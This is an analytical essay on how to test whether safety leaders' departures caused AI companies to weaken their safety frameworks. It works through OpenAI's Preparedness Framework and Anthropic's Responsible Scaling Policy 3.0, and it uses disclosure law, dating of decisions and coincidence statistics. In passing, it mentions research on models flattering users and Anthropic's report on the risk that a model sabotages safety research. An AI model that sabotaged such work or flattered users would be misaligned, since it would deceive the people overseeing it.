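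An investigator can make more progress by studying a smaller event, the reassignment of the team's leader. According to TNW, Dylan Scandinaro, who ran Preparedness, moved after about five months to work on AI that improves itself. If so, his reassignment counts as a departure whether or not the team broke up. To study the effects of a breakup, the investigator would first need stronger evidence that it happened, such as organization charts from June and August or the names of those who approved risk assessments before and after.

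In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. TNW observed that this restraint came only after the team most associated with it had gone, but cautioned that the sequence didn't prove a connection. Researchers have to check first whether the team had in fact gone, because if it hadn't, there is no such sequence to explain.

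### What leavers write, and why others stay silent

The most useful parts of a departing employee's letter are the specific claims. Jan Leike's statement that his division was "struggling" for computing resources, which TechCentral also reported, is more useful than his complaint about "shiny products", which is a judgment about a whole company. He managed the division, and the company's records could confirm or refute what he said about it.

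A leaver's next job can also affect how much their testimony is worth. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, declared in a 2025 court filing that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees. Fortune (2025) noted that Markov now worked for Anthropic, a direct competitor. That is a reason to look for documents or for witnesses without such a tie, though it doesn't make the declaration false. A leaver who still owns shares in a former employer may have the opposite interest, because they could lose money by criticizing it.

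In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

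Such a penalty makes a former colleague's silence weaker evidence that a departure did not cause a policy change. Suppose a company dropped a clause because a safety leader had left, and a colleague who knew this resigned soon afterwards. Suppose also, to use invented figures, that the colleague would speak up 60% of the time if free to do so, but only 5% of the time if speaking could cost millions. If the departure had nothing to do with the clause, the colleague would have nothing to reveal and would stay silent either way. Without the penalty, silence is therefore 2.5 times as likely if the departure did not cause the change as if it did (100% against 40%). With the penalty, it is only 1.05 times as likely (100% against 95%). Any penalty large enough to keep nearly everyone quiet makes silence almost worthless as evidence.

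Before May 2024 an outsider could easily have misread a lack of complaints, because the exit agreement was itself secret. An investigator should therefore ask about exit terms before inferring anything from silence.

In its response, the company told different audiences different things. Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in a leaked memo quoted by Windows Central that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay. Kwon's admission is easier to believe because it made the company look worse.

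OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The silence of people who left later is therefore somewhat more informative, but they may still have a duty to keep company documents confidential, which would normally cover drafts of a safety framework. Sun Journal reported that in June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to exempt staff from confidentiality agreements when they warn about risks. Platformer found the public charges thin and suggested that such agreements might be the reason.

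### When the evidence is missing

Silence is one kind of missing evidence. Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, recommend that researchers first ask how the evidence would have come to exist, and in particular whether the people in the explanation would have chosen to leave traces of what they did and why. Researchers need to answer this before they can judge whether the absence of such traces counts against the explanation.

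In the five-step chain from a departure to a weakened clause, missing evidence counts more against some steps than others. A safety leader who objects to a change has good reason to do so in writing, because a record protects the leader if something later goes wrong. If an investigator with access to the company's email finds no objection, that counts against the first step. Executives who wait until the leader has gone before weakening the clause have good reason to discuss it in person, so the lack of an email connecting the two events counts very little against this explanation.

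The missing email is at least as consistent with no conversation as with a private one, so it doesn't support the explanation either.

These inferences assume that somebody has looked for the evidence. Bennett and Checkel use the example of feeling for change in a pocket. Finding none is strong evidence that the pocket is empty, because coins would be hard to miss. An outsider who has never seen a company's email hasn't made a comparable search. Bennett and Checkel hold that unavailable evidence lowers the highest probability a researcher can give an explanation, but they distinguish it from evidence that contradicts the explanation.

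Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte offer two further remedies. One is to test a mechanism indirectly, with evidence from outside the case. Someone who can't find out what happened at Anthropic in February 2026 could ask people who wrote frameworks elsewhere whether one person's objection ever kept a clause in place. If several said yes, the mechanism would be more believable, though it might still not have operated at Anthropic.

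Researchers can also specify what role each step plays in the explanation, so that strong evidence for one step can make up for a gap at another. The published texts show that the drafters removed the clause, even if no drafts survive. A gap at the first step is more serious, because without evidence that the leader defended the clause, or at least that others expected the leader to, there is little reason to think that the departure removed an obstacle.

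### Justifications that the law requires

California now requires some companies to leave one such trace. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers companies that train the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

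Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, summarized this as a duty to give a "brief justification". The word "brief" isn't in the statute, which sets no minimum or maximum length. The statute also doesn't define "material" or require a company to name who proposed the change, give the date of the decision or record any objections.

Even so, the duty helps investigators because the company must now commit to a reason soon after the change, and later testimony or documents can contradict that reason. If the company obeys the law, investigators can also infer from the publication date that the modification took place no more than 30 days earlier, although work on it may have begun long before. If no justification appears, either the company broke the law or it considered the change immaterial, and a journalist can ask the company which it was.

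A justification shows which reason a company was willing to defend in public. It is still a company statement, probably checked by lawyers, and deserves about as much trust about motive as other company statements. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That discourages invented reasons more than incomplete ones. A company that dropped a clause because competitors were moving faster, and because the person who used to object had left, could truthfully give the first reason and omit the second.

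The penalties are also small. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, cut from $10 million during debate on the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. OpenAI takes in $1 million roughly every 13 minutes, based on the annual revenue of about $40 billion that CTech reported.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator should note each redaction and its date, because a court might later obtain the unredacted text.

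It may also be unclear which document the duty covers. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to address legal requirements, and described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond them. The statute's definition, "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, seems broad enough to cover both. If OpenAI treats only the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal framework, it could weaken the Preparedness Framework without publishing a justification.

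SB 53 also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not if they report it to the press. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymized totals and summaries. A lawful decision to weaken a clause may not qualify as a danger or a violation, so an employee who explains why it happened could still be taking a risk.

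Lawsuits may therefore remain the main way for outsiders to see drafts and messages. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over allegedly inadequate safeguards (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026), and the case could make more of these documents public.

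## Establishing the order in which things were decided

An investigator can often date some of the decisions behind a revision without seeing the company's drafts and messages, and those dates can rule out explanations that the publication date leaves open. A revision begins when somebody proposes it (its onset), which may happen long before anyone writes a draft. Later, somebody with authority decides to adopt it, a board or similar body approves the text, and the company publishes it. A departure also has several dates, the first being when the leader privately decides to leave.

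Outsiders usually learn only when a departure became public and when a revised policy was published, and those dates can fall in the opposite order from the decisions behind them. Suppose executives agree on a weaker safety policy in December. A safety leader reads it in January and decides to resign, the resignation becomes public on 1 February, and the company publishes the policy on 15 February. The public sees a departure followed two weeks later by a revision, although the company made its decision before the leader did.

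A departure can also begin to have effects before the announcement. Colleagues may stop consulting a leader who has given notice, and a leader who has decided to leave may stop fighting for a clause before telling anyone. A departure could therefore affect a framework as early as the date of the private decision, which perhaps only the leader knows.

### The order each explanation requires

| Explanation | What must have come first | Dates that would rule it out |
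|---|---|---|
| The departure started the revision | The leader's decision to leave, before the onset | A proposal older than the decision to leave |
| The departure removed an obstacle | The leader's decision to leave, before the company's final decision; the onset can be earlier | A final decision older than the decision to leave |
| Common cause | The executives' change of course, before both the decision to leave and the decision on the text | A decision to leave that is older than the change of course |
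| Anticipation | The onset, before the leader's decision to leave | A decision to leave that is older than the proposal |
| Coincidence | Nothing in particular | None |
| Competition or outside pressure | The competitor's launch or the government's demand, before the company's decision | A company decision older than the launch or demand |
| Publication signal | Approval of the text and news of the departure, before executives fixed the publication date | A publication date that executives fixed before they knew of the departure |

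The same dates can fit several of these explanations. If someone proposes a revision, the leader then decides to leave, and the company makes its final decision after that, the leader may have left because they expected the change, or their departure may have removed an obstacle to it. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator needs evidence of what the leader knew and whether they had been objecting to the revision.

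Exact dates are also rare. Suppose we know only a range of dates in which the leader gave notice and another in which the company made its decision. We can be certain which came first only if one range ends before the other begins.

### What version 3.0 changed

At Anthropic, the disputed clause is the pledge to pause. The company had described its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI reads this as implying a pause whenever the safeguards fell short. The pledge always had an exception, which in version 1.0 applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. In version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.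 The company had therefore already loosened the pledge once, 16 months before Sharma left.

Before version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic planned on strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. It now plans on more modest safeguards and will go further if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. In the new version, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

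Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The first is when it is clearly ahead of everyone else and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

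The table sorts the main changes, most of which GovAI identified.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards fell short, with an exception for competitors' behavior | Promised in two situations, both of which depend on competitors | Weaker |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry | Weaker |
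| Automated AI research | A written case for safety once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold, with the written case only recommended | Weaker |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Removed without explanation | Weaker |
| Safeguards already in use | In force since May 2025 | Kept | Neutral |
| Risk reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall risk assessment every three to six months, covering some internal models too | Stronger |
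| Outside review | Comments from outside experts | A published review, but only for highly capable models and heavily redacted reports | Stronger |
| Safety goals | No equivalent | A public roadmap, which is not binding | Stronger |

Losing a safety leader might explain why weaker clauses got through, but it hardly explains why the company added risk reports and a roadmap. If one person had designed the whole package to replace rigid commitments with more openness, that would explain both the additions and the removals.

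### When the rewrite began

GovAI names that person as Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0. He had worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the framework as his main task. He says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before Sharma resigned. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave similar dates in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), saying that executives discussed the change for nearly a year and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made the decision in February 2026.

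Both men had a reason to describe a long process, because it makes the change look considered. They are also colleagues whose accounts came out on the same day, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses. But it is hard to believe that the work began much later than they said. On 24 February Anthropic published a 19-page policy, a roadmap and a first risk report, and it could hardly have started all of that after 9 February.

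The dates rule out the version of the claim in which Sharma's departure started the revision. He would have had to decide to leave by about February 2025. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reports that Sharma had led the safeguards research team since its launch in 2025, so he would have been planning his exit at about the time he took the post, or earlier.

Matching each departure with the next revision can link it to the wrong change. Anthropic published version 2.1 in March 2025 and version 2.2 in May, both after Karnofsky had begun pushing to replace the policy. If a safety leader had resigned in April 2025 over the planned rewrite, this method would have paired the resignation with version 2.2, a small amendment about insider threats.

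### The decision in February

It is harder to tell whether the departure affected the final decision. Kaplan's account places that decision between 1 and 24 February. Sharma told colleagues in his letter that his last day "will be February 9th", so he probably gave notice before then, perhaps weeks before. The two ranges overlap, so Amodei may have decided before Sharma gave notice or after he left, as long as the board still had time to give the approval that changes to the policy require.

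Karnofsky wished that the change had come much sooner and described the process as long and laborious. Somebody may have resisted it, and an investigator should ask who. But a rewrite of this size might take a year even if everybody agreed, and nothing in Sharma's letter suggests that he resisted. The work he listed was research on why AI models flatter their users, defenses against bioterrorism, and one of the first safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

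The company's other publications don't narrow the range. On 5 February Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The accompanying report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), still applied the old thresholds and described what the policy would require if a model crossed them. Staff would have written this whether or not they knew of a decision to change the policy, because the old policy applied until a new one took effect.

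The previous November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the policy "currently" required a certain argument about safety. People use that word even about rules that nobody plans to change, so it may look like a hint of a coming change only in hindsight.

### What Sharma wrote

Sharma spent most of the letter thanking his colleagues, discussing values and describing what he wanted to do next, which he hoped would include studying poetry. He also described a world "in peril" from several connected crises. He came closest to complaining when he wrote about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He had seen this in himself, in wider society and at Anthropic, where he thought people constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most".

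He did not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy, the pledge to pause, the Pentagon or any particular incident. He also did not say when he had decided to leave or whether he had seen a draft of version 3.0. According to NDTV, people online speculated that the company had compromised on safety to ship products faster.

Sharma's complaint about pressure would fit anticipation, because a plan to drop a pledge could be one such pressure, but it would fit a common cause just as well. He also wrote that he had seen the problem "throughout my time here", which makes it less likely that he left over a single recent decision, although that decision could have been the last of many.

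His silence about the policy is weak evidence because version 3.0 was still unpublished when he wrote on 9 February. If he left because of it, he could not have said so without revealing a confidential draft. Continued silence after 24 February would be stronger evidence. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns, so people who leave should have less to fear from speaking out than those who left OpenAI before May 2024.

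Sharma may have known that the rewrite was coming. Karnofsky mentioned a fair amount of discussion inside the company about whether the new roadmap would work as well as the old commitments. For each goal in the roadmap, he and his colleagues asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought it achievable. Safeguards are one of the roadmap's four subjects, so Sharma, as head of safeguards research, was an obvious person to ask. Sharma could therefore have left because he anticipated the rewrite, but showing that would take a dated message or his own testimony.

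Another safety researcher, Dylan Scandinaro, left Anthropic in the same month as Sharma, announcing in early February that he was going to run Preparedness at OpenAI. His departure also came before version 3.0, and he too warned publicly about extreme harm from AI. Commentators paired the revision with Sharma probably because more people had heard of him. His resignation drew roughly a million views in 48 hours, according to Fortune (2026). Hawley lists two further departures from Anthropic in early 2026, and when several people leave within weeks, one of them may well do so shortly before a revision by chance.

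### The reasons given for the change

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- Its tests had reached a "zone of ambiguity". Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
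- One company acting alone might find the safeguards for the most capable models impossible to put in place. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the best-equipped state hackers "currently not possible".

Kaplan put more weight on competitors when he spoke to TIME, but he also argued that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. Journalists could draw different conclusions from this. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), a CNN story published by CP24, attributes the change to competition in its first sentence, but near the end it describes Kaplan as suggesting that Anthropic made the change more for safety than because of competition.

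Karnofsky, who wrote that he was speaking only for himself, gave design flaws in the old policy as the main reason for the rewrite. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy could have forced the company into a costly pause. He felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments. He also denied that a loss of hope in regulation had prompted the rewrite, because he did not consider that loss recent.

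These reasons are compatible, but most don't explain the timing. The political climate had been unfavorable for some time, and Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen".

The progress of the company's own models explains the date better. The evidence is also more trustworthy, because Anthropic published it before it had to defend version 3.0. In November 2025, it wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores above which it could no longer easily rule out dangerous autonomy. It also said the case that the model fell short of the next weapons threshold was "less clear" than it would have liked. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had exceeded most of the limits on short research tasks, and the company was relying mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model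 could replace an entry-level researcher, but some thought it might be close with powerful enough supporting software.

Anthropic's commitments under the old policy would soon have become burdensome. Karnofsky reported that the company's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and he thought that waiting until the last moment would send a worse signal to other companies. This would explain why the company acted in early 2026 rather than in 2028, regardless of who had resigned. It doesn't explain why the decision came in February rather than in April, so the departure could still have affected the timing.

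### The Pentagon's deadline

On 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday evening to let the military use the company's models without restriction. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Hegseth threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or to use emergency production powers against it. The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* placed the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign".

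Press reports sometimes got the order wrong. CP24's story puts Hegseth's meeting with Amodei on the same Tuesday as the policy change, but a later sentence puts the change "a day after" the ultimatum. Axios reported the ultimatum on 24 February, and *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the same date. A researcher who relied only on CP24's later sentence would wrongly place the ultimatum a day before the policy change.

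The ultimatum cannot have produced the new text. TIME posted its article about the change, with Kaplan's explanation, at 3 p.m. Eastern time that same day, and Karnofsky had already collected comments on previews of the policy. The wider dispute is a more serious rival explanation because it began earlier. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), from mid-February, describes "months of difficult negotiations". The dispute did not start the rewrite unless those negotiations began by February 2025. Like the departure, it could still have influenced the final decision or the choice of day.

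The subject of the dispute makes even that influence doubtful. Anthropic was refusing to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The pledge to pause concerned when the company would stop developing more powerful models. Dropping it gave Hegseth nothing he is known to have asked for. Two days later Anthropic rejected the ultimatum, and on 27 February Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. If Anthropic had rewritten its safety framework to placate the Pentagon, it would probably have conceded something on those two uses.

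Anthropic also told the Wall Street Journal that the change had nothing to do with the negotiations, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols*. CNN first reported that a link was "not clear", but its updated story, Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, cites a source familiar with the matter who called the two unrelated. That source may well work for Anthropic, so both denials may come from the company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying a link, and the dates and the content of the dispute are better evidence.

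### A report that looked like a reply

Some readers had already linked Sharma's resignation to a different document two weeks before version 3.0 came out. On 10 February, the day after he left, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, for example by tampering with safety research. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) describes how readers combined the two events into a story in which a safety leader resigns and the company rushes out a report to show that it takes safety seriously.

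In this case, the dates are public. Anthropic committed in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, in November 2025, to writing such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. On 5 February, four days before Sharma's announcement, it said in the Opus 4.6 system card that it had already prepared the report and would publish it "shortly after the launch". Sharma may have given private notice before 5 February, so the later card does not rule out that the report was a response to that notice. The November commitment makes this very unlikely, because he would have had to tell the company at least two months before he left.

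An investigator should use the first published copy of the Opus 4.6 card, because Anthropic edited the passage containing the promise on 10 February. It added the word "frontier" to match the November wording and linked to the finished report. The later copy of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records these edits in a changelog. Without the changelog or the earlier copy, a skeptic could reasonably suspect that the company had inserted the whole promise after Sharma left.

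Anthropic also wrote on X on 11 February that it was "delivering on that commitment", in a post NDTV reproduced. The company posted this after the resignation, so it would be poor evidence without the system cards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not change in the week of the departure. Its changelog has no entry between version 2.2 in May 2025 and version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Anthropic did update the policy's web page on 10 February, the day after the departure, to announce the risk report. A researcher who recorded every page update as a revision would have mistaken this for a policy change.

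The resignation might still have affected the exact day the risk report came out, because "shortly after the launch" left the company some choice. But it came out five days after the launch, about when a reader of the 5 February system card would have expected it.

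## How much closeness in time is worth

If safety leaders often leave a company, one of them will probably have left shortly before any given policy revision, even if the two events are unrelated. An investigator can estimate how likely such a coincidence is, and therefore how strongly the timing supports a causal claim.

### The chance of a coincidence

If departures happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per month, the chance of at least one in the *w* months before a revision is 1 − e^(−*rw*), where e is about 2.718. To see why, we can divide the *w* months into *n* very short intervals. The chance of a departure in each interval is about *rw*/*n*, so the chance that nobody leaves in any of them is about (1 − *rw*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−*rw*) as the intervals get shorter.

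Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2015), in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*, used similar reasoning to ask whether floods set off epidemics. Their formula treats the number of earlier events as fixed, so if *N* departures fall at random in a period of *T* months, the chance that at least one lands in the window is 1 − (1 − *w*/*T*)^*N*. The two formulas give similar answers when the window is much shorter than the period.

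### Six departures from OpenAI

OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and announced the second on 15 April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The two dates are 484 days apart, just under 16 months. Obsolete names safety leaders who left their posts in that period, and their exits count as six events.

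| Who left the post | When | Time before the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, Superalignment | 14 May 2024 | 11 months |
| Aleksander Mądry, Preparedness | Mid-July 2024 | 9 months |
| John Schulman, alignment | Early August 2024 | 8 months |
| Miles Brundage, AGI Readiness | 25 October 2024 | Almost 6 months |
| Lilian Weng, safety systems | November 2024 | About 5 months |
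| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Preparedness | About 24 March 2025 | 3 weeks |

Sutskever's and Leike's departures count as one event because the two led the same team and, as Fortune (2024) reported, announced their exits one right after the other. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* and CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* both date Mądry's move to the week before the news broke. Altman confirmed it on 23 July, according to Reuters (2024). Schulman had announced his departure by 6 August, when SiliconANGLE published *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024). In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage gave "this Friday" as his last day, and Fortune (2024) covered the resignation on Thursday 24 October. Candela's date is the least exact because it rests on the words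 "three weeks ago" in a post of 14 April.

Six departures in 16 months give a rate of *r* = 0.375 per month. For a three-month window, *rw* is 1.125, and the chance of at least one departure is 68%. For a one-month window, the chance is 31%. The fixed-number formula gives 71% and 32%.

We can turn these figures into a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Suppose a departure that caused the revision would be certain to fall within the window. The likelihood ratio is then 100% divided by 68%, or about 1.5, for a three-month window, and about 3.2 for a one-month window. Someone who first gave the causal claim a 20% chance against pure coincidence should raise that to only 27% on learning that a safety leader had left in the previous three months.

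The departure under test arguably should not count toward the background rate. Investigators noticed this revision partly because Candela had just moved, and if work on the revision led to the move, the move was not a background event. If only the other five departures count, *r* is 0.3125. The chance of a coincidence falls to 61% for three months and 27% for one, and the highest possible likelihood ratios rise to 1.6 and 3.7.

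These ratios are upper limits because a departure that causes a revision may happen before the window begins. Anthropic's rewrite, for example, took about a year. Suppose that a departure that caused a revision had only a 50% chance of falling in the three months before it. Since other departures might fall in those months anyway, the chance of finding at least one would be 80%, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.6 to 1.3.

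The rate is also uncertain. Six random events in 16 months are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate from 0.14 to 0.82 per month. The chance of a coincidence is therefore between 13% and 56% for a one-month window and between 34% and 91% for a three-month window. Donges and colleagues warn that their estimates become reliable only with many events.

The timing would be better evidence at a company where safety leaders rarely leave. A one-month window could give a likelihood ratio as high as 10 only if departures averaged no more than one every nine and a half months. OpenAI averaged one every two months and three weeks.

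### Who counts as a safety leader

The departure rate depends heavily on who is on the list. SiliconANGLE described Schulman as having played a key role in product development, while Obsolete called him the alignment lead. Gizmodo's July 2026 timeline covers the same period but includes only two people from the table above, Leike and Brundage. At the other extreme, Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that the staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 people to about 16 during 2024. If nobody joined, about 14 people left in roughly eight months.

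| Who counts | Departures per month | Chance of at least one in one month | In three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and Brundage, as in Gizmodo's timeline | 0.125 | 12% | 31% |
| The five events before Candela's | 0.3125 | 27% | 61% |
| All six events | 0.375 | 31% | 68% |
| All AGI safety staff, by Kokotajlo's estimate | 1.75 | 83% | 99% |

Gizmodo's list includes no departures in the three months before the second version came out, so there is no coincidence to explain. A month without a departure would have been unusual under Kokotajlo's broad definition.

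People often draw up such lists after the revision, or at least after the departure that interests them. Obsolete published its list on the day the second version appeared, in an article about Candela. A list made afterward can mislead in two ways. If it includes minor figures from the whole period, *r* rises and the coincidence looks more ordinary than it is. If it includes a minor figure only because that person left just before the revision, it creates a coincidence that would not have appeared in a list made earlier.

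### Departures that come in clusters

The formula assumes that one departure doesn't make another more likely, but at OpenAI it clearly did. Reuters reported that Candela and Weng took over Mądry's team, so Candela could leave that post only because Mądry had left it first. When Brundage resigned, OpenAI split up the AGI Readiness team, and Rosie Campbell, who worked on that team, left soon afterwards.

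A reorganization can also remove several people at once. In July 2026 Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, resigned four days before the news that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as head of safety systems. Axios listed their departures and that of the head of ethics alongside those of executives who had nothing to do with safety. One of its sources called the changes a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. An investigator who treated the three safety departures as separate events would probably be counting one decision three times.

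Kokotajlo said the 2024 exits had "not been like a coordinated thing" and that people were individually giving up. People who decide separately can still be reacting to the same events, and Kokotajlo linked the exits to a shift toward commercial products.

In the table of six, nobody leaves for almost five months, then five people leave within about six months, and about four more months pass before Candela's move. Such clustering lowers the chance that a randomly chosen window contains a departure, because several departures fall in the same few windows, but it raises the chance for any revision published during a cluster. If the same upheavals produce both departures and revisions, the two will fall close together more often than the formula predicts, even if neither causes the other.

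Donges and colleagues faced this problem with floods and epidemics. They found that about 20% of epidemics came within a month after a flood in the same country, more than chance would explain. They also found an excess of floods and epidemics about a year apart, but cautioned that this might be because both cluster in the rainy season. At an AI company, a funding round or a major product launch could similarly make departures and policy changes cluster.

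*CoinCalc* (Siegmund, Siegmund and Donner, 2016) offers a partial remedy. The software generates artificial series of events by drawing at random from the real waiting times between events, so short and long gaps are about as common as in the real data. It then counts how often the artificial series coincide. But six departures have only five gaps between them, too few to show the usual pattern. The method also doesn't preserve the order of the gaps, so it would miss a tendency for one short gap to follow another.

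### Windows chosen to fit

Investigators who already know the dates can choose a window that makes the coincidence look impressive. Candela left the role about 22 days before the second version came out. At a rate of 0.375 departures per month, a 22-day window has a 24% chance of containing one, so the likelihood ratio can be at most 4.2, compared with 1.5 for a three-month window. If investigators count from Candela's public post instead, they can use a one-day window, which lowers the chance of a coincidence to 1.2% and raises the apparent likelihood ratio to about 80.

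That last figure is badly wrong because it depends on the assumption that a departure that caused the revision was certain to become public the day before publication. A narrow window makes a coincidence less likely, but it usually also makes the evidence less likely if the departure did cause the revision.

In employment law, workers who say that an employer punished them for a complaint often point to how soon the punishment followed. Under recent California statutes, courts presume retaliation if the punishment came within 90 days, though the employer can rebut the presumption, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *4th Circuit Gives Clarity on Temporal Proximity Arguments in Retaliation Claims*. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but legislators chose it in advance, so nobody can adjust it to fit a particular case.

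### Lists and windows fixed in advance

An investigator of AI companies can do the same by writing down the list and the window before the next revision. Listing posts works better than listing names. In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee whose original members included Mądry, Weng, Schulman, the head of security and the chief scientist. A list of those names would have left out Candela, who took over Preparedness two months later. A list that included "head of Preparedness" would have covered both Mądry's move and Candela's.

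A short list fixed in advance also gives the timing more weight. Suppose an investigator had decided in December 2023 to watch only the head of Preparedness, the post most closely tied to the framework, with a one-month window. Two departures in 16 months give a 12% chance of a coincidence and a likelihood ratio of up to 8.5. An investigator who picks that post today, knowing who left in March 2025, can't claim the same ratio.

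The next check is to move the window to placebo dates, which are arbitrary dates on which OpenAI published no new framework. If most of them also follow a departure, a departure before the real date is unremarkable. We can test every day between the two versions that has a full window before it, dating Mądry's move to 17 July 2024 and Weng's to 15 November. About three-quarters of those days have a departure in the preceding three months, and about a third have one in the preceding month. Leaving out Candela's move lowers the shares to 70% and 29%. Because this check uses the actual departure dates, including any clusters, it doesn't need to assume that departures happen at random.

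It also helps to count how many departures were soon followed by a revision. Donges and colleagues distinguish this from counting how many outcomes soon followed an event, and the two rates can differ widely. For example, a flood came shortly before about 20% of epidemics, but an epidemic came shortly after only about 7% of floods. OpenAI's one revision in this period came within three months of a departure, but only one of the six departures came within three months of the revision. If the six had been spread evenly over the 16 months, 1.1 of them would have fallen in the last three.

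Departures after a revision are a useful comparison because they can't have caused it. If as many leaders leave in the three months after revisions as in the three months before, the clustering probably has some cause other than departures leading to revisions. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and Achiam and Heidecke left within about two months. If they had left in April, people might well have blamed their departures for whatever they disliked in the document.

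Neither Gizmodo nor The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* mentions a safety leader leaving OpenAI in the three months after the April 2025 revision. That is weak evidence that nobody left, since both articles also omit Candela's move. A fair comparison requires searching for departures after the revision as thoroughly as others have searched for departures before it.

### Why a likely coincidence doesn't rule out a cause

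The 68% figure is the chance of finding a departure in the window if departures and revisions are unrelated, not the chance that they are unrelated. To estimate that second chance, an investigator also needs to judge how plausible the causal explanation was to begin with and how well it predicts the same evidence. In the calculations for the six departures, the likelihood ratio stays above 1, so the timing slightly favors the causal claim over coincidence.

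A long gap doesn't disprove causation either. In a January retaliation case, the Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court in the western United States, held that a lower court was wrong to reject a causal link because of the time that had passed, writing that "proximity in time is not essential to establish causation". A departure could likewise weaken a framework a year later, when the company next reviewed a clause and nobody was left to defend it.

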